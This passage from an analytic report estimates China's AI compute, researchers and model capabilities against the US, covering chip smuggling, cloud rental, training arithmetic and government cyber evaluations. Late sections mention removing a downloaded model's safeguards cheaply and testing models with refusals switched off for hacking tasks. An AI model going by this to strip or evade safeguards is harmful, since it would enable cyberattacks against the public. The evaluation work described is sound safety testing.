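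Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might legal shipments through a third country. The figures also cover only one route, so they can't establish the total.

### Capacity rented abroad

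Chinese companies can also use chips they never import, by sending work over the internet to data centres abroad. The American cloud companies that Zakaria asked would not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. He therefore added up the projects he knew of, the largest being a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total by a factor to account for those he had not found.

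*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that American cloud companies hold, considers what might remain after American laboratories take their share, and arrives at bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is what China could conceivably rent, far more than anyone has evidence that it does rent. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an IFP estimate that rented capacity could be a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. Zakaria's figures already put it above a third.

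Analysts can easily count the same chips as both smuggled and rented. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia located the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 are in China, they count as smuggled, but if they are in another Southeast Asian data centre serving Chinese customers, they count as rented. An analyst who adds the total from a smuggling study to the total from a cloud study may include them twice.

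On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at this kind of rental. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers of American AI chips need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company. For those shipments, the exporter must report monthly instead. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

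The rule may help analysts as well as restrict supply. Chip suppliers must be able to provide information about who owns a data centre's customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American analysts could replace some of Zakaria's guesses with these records. But a Chinese company that wants more than 750 chips now has a reason to rent them through intermediaries, and the records may not identify that company.

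Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays two reports from late November on the effects of tighter rental rules. Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that Asian data centres had spare capacity. Both reports are consistent with a large loss of rented compute, but they are early signs because the 90 days have not ended. Laboratories also delay releases for many other reasons.

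### Checking the national total

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino attempted an independent check that starts from the work Chinese chips do. He estimated that serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems and other uses takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so this work requires 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives just under 560,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, which raised the total to 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's estimate.

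The two men did not share their numbers until they had finished, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the last assumption, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. At 15 percent he would have reached 3.7 million. The two totals also may not cover the same chips, since Corvino describes his as a stock of purchased hardware and more than a third of Zakaria's is rented.

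Agreement about the chips inside China is more reassuring. Excluding rental, Zakaria's figures total about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's smuggling report implies about 1.9 million, with more smuggled chips and fewer from other sources. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If the citation is right, that would equal about 1.6 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 0.8 million in 8-bit, and the comment doesn't give the precision.

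Every estimate of a country's total computing power needs a date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a large part of any country's stock may be less than a year old.

### From the national total to one developer

Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burned out. Smuggled Nvidia hardware may fail sooner or stay broken for longer, because Nvidia won't service it. Other chips are in crates, or in buildings that still lack power or cooling. Satellite images help most with this part of the estimate.

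Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour rose from the towers, so Epoch did not count it as fully running. By May satellite images showed cars outside and coloured smears over the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Epoch estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, worked out which chips Huawei could have installed and assumed that the racks were 76 percent full, a rate reported for the surrounding district. By August Epoch put the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts. The type of chip and how full the racks are remain the hardest parts of the estimate to check by satellite.

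Estimating compute from power supply can mislead an analyst who uses another country's conversion rate. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Applying the American rate to Horinger's power would give Huawei nearly twice the compute it has there. Lists of known sites usually underestimate compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

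The next step is to find out who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside those labs, so dividing a national total by the number of leading laboratories would greatly overestimate each one's share. Company filings and leaks are better guides. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but thinks Nvidia's chips are eight to ten times as fast in frontier training. He also points out that chips from different Chinese makers use different software and connections, so a developer can't simply join them into one training cluster.

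A laboratory uses even its own chips for more than training its next model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving users. Cunningham thinks the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, with the rest going to experiments, smaller trial models and later training. If both estimates held for a laboratory, it would put about a tenth of its year's computing into the final run. This is only a rough guide, because a laboratory can put most of its chips on one run for a few weeks and then return them to other work.

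### From chips to a training run

The computation used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. *Utilisation* here means the share of the rated speed that goes into useful training over the whole run, after accounting for time lost to waiting and breakdowns.

Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. It runs them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. The run then performs

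100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An analyst might know only that the rival has between 50,000 and 200,000 chips and that utilisation is between 25 and 45 percent. The lowest values give about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the highest about 7 × 10²⁶. The high and low estimates differ by a factor of four for the number of chips but by less than two for utilisation, so the analyst should first try to narrow the chip estimate.

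The usual utilisation figures may also be too high for Chinese hardware. Cunningham assumes that Ascend chips reach 30 percent of their rated speed while training runs normally, and that failures and restarts limit productive time to 40 to 75 percent. Overall utilisation is then 12 to 22 percent. If the 100,000 chips in the example were Ascends with the same total rated speed, the central estimate would fall to between a third and a little over half of 3.1 × 10²⁶.

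### Checking a claim by DeepSeek

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, an analyst can estimate the computation without knowing anything about the chips:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

A *token* is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the model takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula uses *active* parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

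The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high.

DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. That is about 10 billion seconds, so each chip performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is 17 percent of the chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for most of the work, or 33 percent of its 16-bit speed. Both are well within what the hardware can do, so the reported hours are plausible. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 hours, each chip would have needed to run at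 92 percent of its 8-bit speed, and an analyst should not have believed it.

The check is less able to detect a moderate understatement, because DeepSeek supplied both the hours and the token count. Corvino multiplies the reported hours by 1.5 because he thinks Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate their chip use. The 8-bit utilisation would then be 11 percent, which is poor but possible.

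The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million is the 2.788 million hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. If Cunningham's figure of a fifth applies to V3, the computing for the whole project would have cost at least $28 million at the same hourly price. Comparing $5.6 million with an American laboratory's annual budget is therefore a poor way to judge which of them works more cheaply.

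Cunningham applied the same formula to LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The result was about 10²⁵ FLOP, which he thinks such a cluster could complete in about 33 days. He also inferred which chips Meituan had probably used. The company had mentioned that each had less memory than an H800, which ruled out Huawei's newer chips. He considers Meituan's claim feasible, though nobody outside the company can verify it.

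### What compute can show

A compute estimate is most useful for ruling out claims. Suppose someone claimed that Huawei had used Horinger to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. At the top of Cunningham's utilisation range, the run would take nearly two years, even if it used all the chips there in August 2026 full-time. The site did not have that many chips until August, so the claim would be false unless Huawei had much more compute elsewhere.

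This limits how much training a rival can do, but how capable its models can become also depends on how efficiently it trains them. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that some Western commentators place at the frontier, probably took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The estimate uses LongCat's token count because Moonshot has not published its own. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a 2023 American executive order required reporting. An analyst who assumed that a frontier model must exceed 10²⁶ FLOP would have overlooked Kimi K3.

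A large stock of chips also does not show that a rival has trained anything with them. The cooling fans at Horinger would run whether Huawei was training a frontier model or renting out the chips, and a satellite image would look much the same.

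## Estimating the rival's researchers and methods

Two laboratories with the same chips can produce very different models if one of them has better methods. Methods include the design of the model, the way it is trained and the preparation of its training data. Researchers treat them as a multiplier on compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, it is worth as much as twice the chips.

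Experienced AI researchers have much unpublished knowledge, such as which data to throw away or how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong, and they take it with them when they move. Analysts therefore count a rival's researchers as a proxy for its methods, and look at where they trained, where they work and whether they are moving.

### Where the authors of leading papers work

Most counts start from NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference. The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker recorded the education and employers of 675 authors sampled from the 2019 conference, and did the same for 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly sampled papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

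| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Still in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |

These figures show that China trains many more AI researchers than it used to and keeps more of them. They are weaker evidence that it now employs more of the best ones. As The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many leading American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. NeurIPS also covers all of machine learning, and most of its authors have never trained a frontier model.

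Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed individuals instead. Of the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Yet The Economist found that among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Both findings can be true if established researchers mostly stay in America and younger ones increasingly go home.

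Even a few returning researchers can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, is only one percent of the sample, but he founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

A narrower approach is to study everyone who worked on a particular set of models. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. It found institutional records for 201. Of these, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for only one year.

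The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) added two papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of the 271 with known affiliations. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers.

Some of the records look wrong. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, a Texas cancer centre and Boston Children's Hospital. OpenAlex lists the hospital as one author's current affiliation. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, though published accounts of his life place his studies and career in China. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other people of the same name, which would make the team look more international than it is. The data would also miss degrees taken abroad by people who published nothing there,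 an error in the opposite direction. The main conclusion, that China can train such a team at home, probably still holds, because The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree.

Zegart and Johnston also used citations to dispute the claim that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The researchers credited on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for those credited on OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most regular authors with OpenAI's whole list, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. By 2026 that median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's own papers heavily. An analyst looking for the next DeepSeek would have to judge researchers before their citations had risen.

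Author lists don't reveal who has the few skills a project cannot do without. The V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 data annotators and 17 people from business and compliance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency. If so, the annotators may matter, and some of the most valuable people may have hardly any citations.

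### Hiring and travel restrictions

One researcher's change of employer is sometimes more informative than a survey. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, joined Tencent as its chief AI scientist. A researcher that senior will know which approaches are worth trying and which have failed, and companies rarely publish their failures.

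The Chinese government has begun to treat such people as strategic assets. Some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September 2026, Beijing added exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industry or technology, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

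Chinese authorities reportedly choose whose travel to restrict by importance to the country, and not only by rank or employer. A foreign agency that obtained the list would learn whom the Chinese government considers important, which would be a better guide than citations, but it wouldn't learn what those people had built. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, suggests that Beijing wants to stop American companies from hiring away its talent with enormous salaries, while fellow researcher Niusha Shafiabady sees an effort to protect capabilities China already has. A government could have either motive whether it was ahead or behind.

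### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic efficiency* is usually measured by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. The standard estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that it falls to about a third, which is equivalent to the eight-month halving that Egan cited. The estimate is for 2012 to 2023 and covers only *pre-training*, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

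Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure. They put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. They then estimated two quantities. The first, *k*, is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute when a developer keeps the same recipe. The second, Δ*b*, is how much capability rose in a year beyond what extra compute explains. The annual gain in efficiency is

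exp(Δ*b* / *k*) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is *k*, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Taken separately, the families give gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and their statistical ranges together run from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. One objection in the LessWrong discussion was that the high figure came from two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and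 Grok 3, because later models look very efficient beside a wasteful one. Capability levels that didn't involve those models still showed falls of 16- to 26-fold per year.

Scher's figure is for catching up, which is easier than reaching a capability first because a follower can copy. It is the more relevant figure for a government judging a rival that is behind, but it is little help in estimating how fast the rival would advance after catching up.

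The gain from a method may also depend on how much compute the rival has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a rival short of chips gets less from the same idea. Such a rival may also find fewer ideas of its own. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

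### Comparing the error with a chip count

In the earlier example of a training run, the high estimate of the rival's chips was four times the low one. Suppose the analyst also knows how efficient the rival's methods were when it last published a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of progress from 3 to 60 times a year. If the rival's methods have improved at some steady rate in that range, the uncertainty grows like this:

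| Months since the last published model | Gain at 3 times a year | Gain at 60 times a year | High estimate divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 60 | 20 |

After about six months, the uncertainty about methods is as large as the uncertainty about chips. After a year, a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be equivalent to a run of anywhere from 9 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the old methods. With both uncertainties combined, the highest estimate of effective compute is 80 times the lowest, and counting every chip correctly would reduce this only to 20 times.

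The range from 3 to 60 is wide partly because the studies measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, which makes a year's uncertainty a factor of three, slightly less than the error in the chip count. Both sides read the same papers, so they share much of the progress, and the shared part cancels out when an analyst compares them. The table therefore overstates the uncertainty about the lag. It is a better guide to how far the rival's next model might exceed its last, and each new release lets the analyst start again from the first row.

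### Reading silence

In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped make, that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

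Flyorov was right, and he had good reasons. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and the people he expected to publish on it had all stopped at the same time. Some physicists had moved to radar and other war work, but that would not easily explain why papers on a whole subject had disappeared. Still, he could infer from the silence only that the Americans thought fission worth hiding, not how far they had got. They did not have a working reactor until December. Soviet spies in Britain had also reported on bomb research by then, so Moscow did not have to rely on missing papers.

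Someone in Beijing who tried the same with AI could explain the fall in the American share of NeurIPS authors, from 59 to 32 percent in six years, without assuming a secret government project. The conference accepted roughly 1,400 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, so the number of American papers probably rose. American companies have also kept their methods from competitors for years. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed, 41 now work for companies, many of them after leaving universities.

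A fall in Chinese publication would be more surprising, because DeepSeek and others have published so much, but it too could have ordinary causes. A company that starts earning money from its models has less reason to publish its methods. Universities might change their rules for promotion, and travel restrictions or American visa refusals might keep authors away from conferences. Even an order from Beijing to stop publishing might be meant only to prevent copying.

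Suppose nine in ten researchers would stop publishing if they joined a secret project, and one in three would stop even if they didn't. One researcher's silence then multiplies the odds of a secret project by 2.7. Multiplying by 2.7 again for each colleague who goes quiet would be a mistake, because a single change in company policy could silence them all.

The most telling pattern, similar to the one Flyorov saw, would be researchers at several institutions ceasing to publish on one narrow topic within a few months while work on neighbouring topics continues to appear. An agency could watch for this by tracking individual researchers, such as the 31 named on every DeepSeek paper. If several of them were missing from the next paper, the agency would still have to find out whether they had joined a state project or a start-up.

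### Surprise and catching up

Talent figures are most useful for judging how likely a rival is to surprise others. DeepSeek's general-purpose model papers had 86 authors in January 2024, 156 in May and 197 in December, a month before R1 surprised officials in Washington. Anyone following those lists would have seen a large, productive team forming outside the best-known Chinese companies. They couldn't have known that this team would produce the surprise rather than another with an equally long list, but a country with many such teams is more likely to produce one.

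Researcher counts also help in estimating how quickly a rival could catch up. Suppose a rival has equally good methods but a sixteenth of the compute, as in IFP's comparison of Chinese and American laboratories, and gains no more chips. Better methods alone would bring it to today's American level in about 30 months if they multiplied its efficiency by 3 each year, 19 months if by 6, 12 months if by 16 and 8 months if by 60. Researcher counts can't establish which rate applies, but a rival with many people able to reproduce a new result is more likely to improve at one of the faster rates.

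Author counts are nearly useless for judging the rival's present capability. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 with 197 authors and R1 the following month with about 200, most of them the same people. R1 was built on V3 and was far better at reasoning, but an analyst could not have learned this from the author lists.

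## Testing the models the rival has released

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so an analyst could have downloaded the model and tested how well it reasoned. Tests of released models measure capability directly, whereas counts of chips and researchers only suggest what a rival might be able to build. The tests are limited because the rival chooses what to release and when.

### How an evaluator tests a foreign model

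In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then. It ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled, so DeepSeek could neither see the questions nor substitute a different model. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The evaluator then has to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call *elicitation*. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, with the maximum amount of reasoning. Small details can matter a lot. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) using a short instruction from the developer on how to lay out an answer. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

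Some of the tests should be unpublished, because a model may have been trained on public questions. CAISI wrote its own test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language. CAISI also used a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. It fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

To compare the rival's model with American ones, CAISI gave them all the same token limits and the same software for working through long tasks. For the GLM-5.2 report it also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, since a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

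CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 times in 100. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI took that gap as the lag.

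An evaluator in Beijing would find most of this harder. The leading American companies keep their best weights private and block users in China, so the evaluator would have to go through intermediaries and test models with their safeguards on. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), American agencies have advised companies that they can secretly send suspected copiers to weaker models or alter the answers they receive. An evaluator running thousands of test questions day and night through pooled accounts would look much like a copier, and so might be given worse answers and conclude that American models are less capable than they are.

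### What the government tests have found

CAISI made its first comparison of this kind in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 40 percent on hacking exercises, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5, but narrowly beat GPT-5 on advanced school mathematics problems.

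V4 Pro's results in 2026 were just as uneven:

| Test | Kind | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions, public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software, public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles, public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software, not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

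On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The table suggests that it did well on familiar public tests and worse on tests its developers couldn't have prepared it for. But it also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so the pattern could also mean that the model is weaker at long practical tasks than at answering questions.

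GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI found its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it was close to Opus 4.6, then four months old. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an independent study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed American models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

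Most of that estimate comes from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also used simulated company networks, which a model has to break into step by step. On the main network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

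The two institutes then examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that each require turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent.

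In the 41 tasks, K3 never reached the last stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The leading American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. These differences are large, but the evidence is narrow. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests. K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, which tests attacks against a single piece of software.

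The general public got a very different impression of the same model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that K3 went to the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so. But Arena's voters judge the programs a model writes, and a model can do well with them without being able to break into a browser.

### Why published gaps disagree

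The Stanford index put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent, based on Arena scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the lead was about 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. But seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported a larger gap on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28 percent lower.

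The Chinese models can't have got that much worse in seven weeks. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse. But the main problem is that percentages from different scales mean different things. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 6 percentage points on the science questions and by 33 on the abstract puzzles. Both models got nearly all the science questions right, so the gap there could not be large. An index of mostly easy tests will show a small gap between any two good models.

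Converting the gap into time makes it easier to compare:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year.

If the frontier gains 15 points a year on some index, a gap of 5 points is 4 months. If the frontier gains only 10 a year, the same 5 points are 6 months. Several of the estimates from 2026 are already in months:

| Published | Evaluator | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Lag |
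|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| November | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 | General | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree much better than the percentages do, though some others fall outside the range. For example, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, puts the gap at two to three months. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could now grow to nine months.

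Statistical error explains only a small part of the remaining disagreement. The American frontier rose from roughly 800 to 1,260 on CAISI's scale in eight months, or about 58 points a month, so CAISI's margin of 28 points either way for V4 Pro equals about two weeks of progress. DeepSeek's choice of tests made a difference of six months. The estimate also depends on which American model V4 Pro is judged to match, because the frontier advances in jumps. One method in the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models* puts V4 Pro five months behind if it counts as level with a group of models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind if it only matches Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

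The evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's May 2026 chart, which shows the gap widening, with one from Artificial Analysis that shows it roughly constant. AISI found the gap narrowing, but only in cyber and only for open-weight models. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did announce the 2025 results by saying "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI published its method and committed to its tests beforehand, and by July it was reporting a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

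### How long the follower needs to catch up

All these lags look backward. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government may be more interested in when the rival will reach *today's* frontier, which depends on the follower's speed and not the leader's:

months to reach today's frontier = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the follower gains in a year.

With a gap of 5 points, a follower that gains 15 points a year needs 4 months to reach today's frontier, one that gains 10 needs 6 months, and one that gains 30 needs 2. The leader will usually have improved by then. If the leader has been gaining 15 points a year, an evaluator would measure a lag of 4 months today, but the follower that takes 6 months to reach today's frontier will be 6 months behind when it gets there.

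The difference matters most after a jump in ability. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that this result did not show whether later open-weight models would make the jump too. In July, K3 completed no attacks on ExploitBench, which suggested that open-weight models might take a while to make the jump.

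Three weeks after the joint test, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, apparently GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. If the developer is right, a Chinese company matched the April jump in about four months, at least in this skill.

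The committees concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example fits a lag of four or five months, within the range AISI had already published. Access to such a model changed more than the lag did, because only Anthropic's chosen partners had Mythos Preview, whereas anyone could download the Chinese model and, by the committees' estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

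### Tuned models and weak tests

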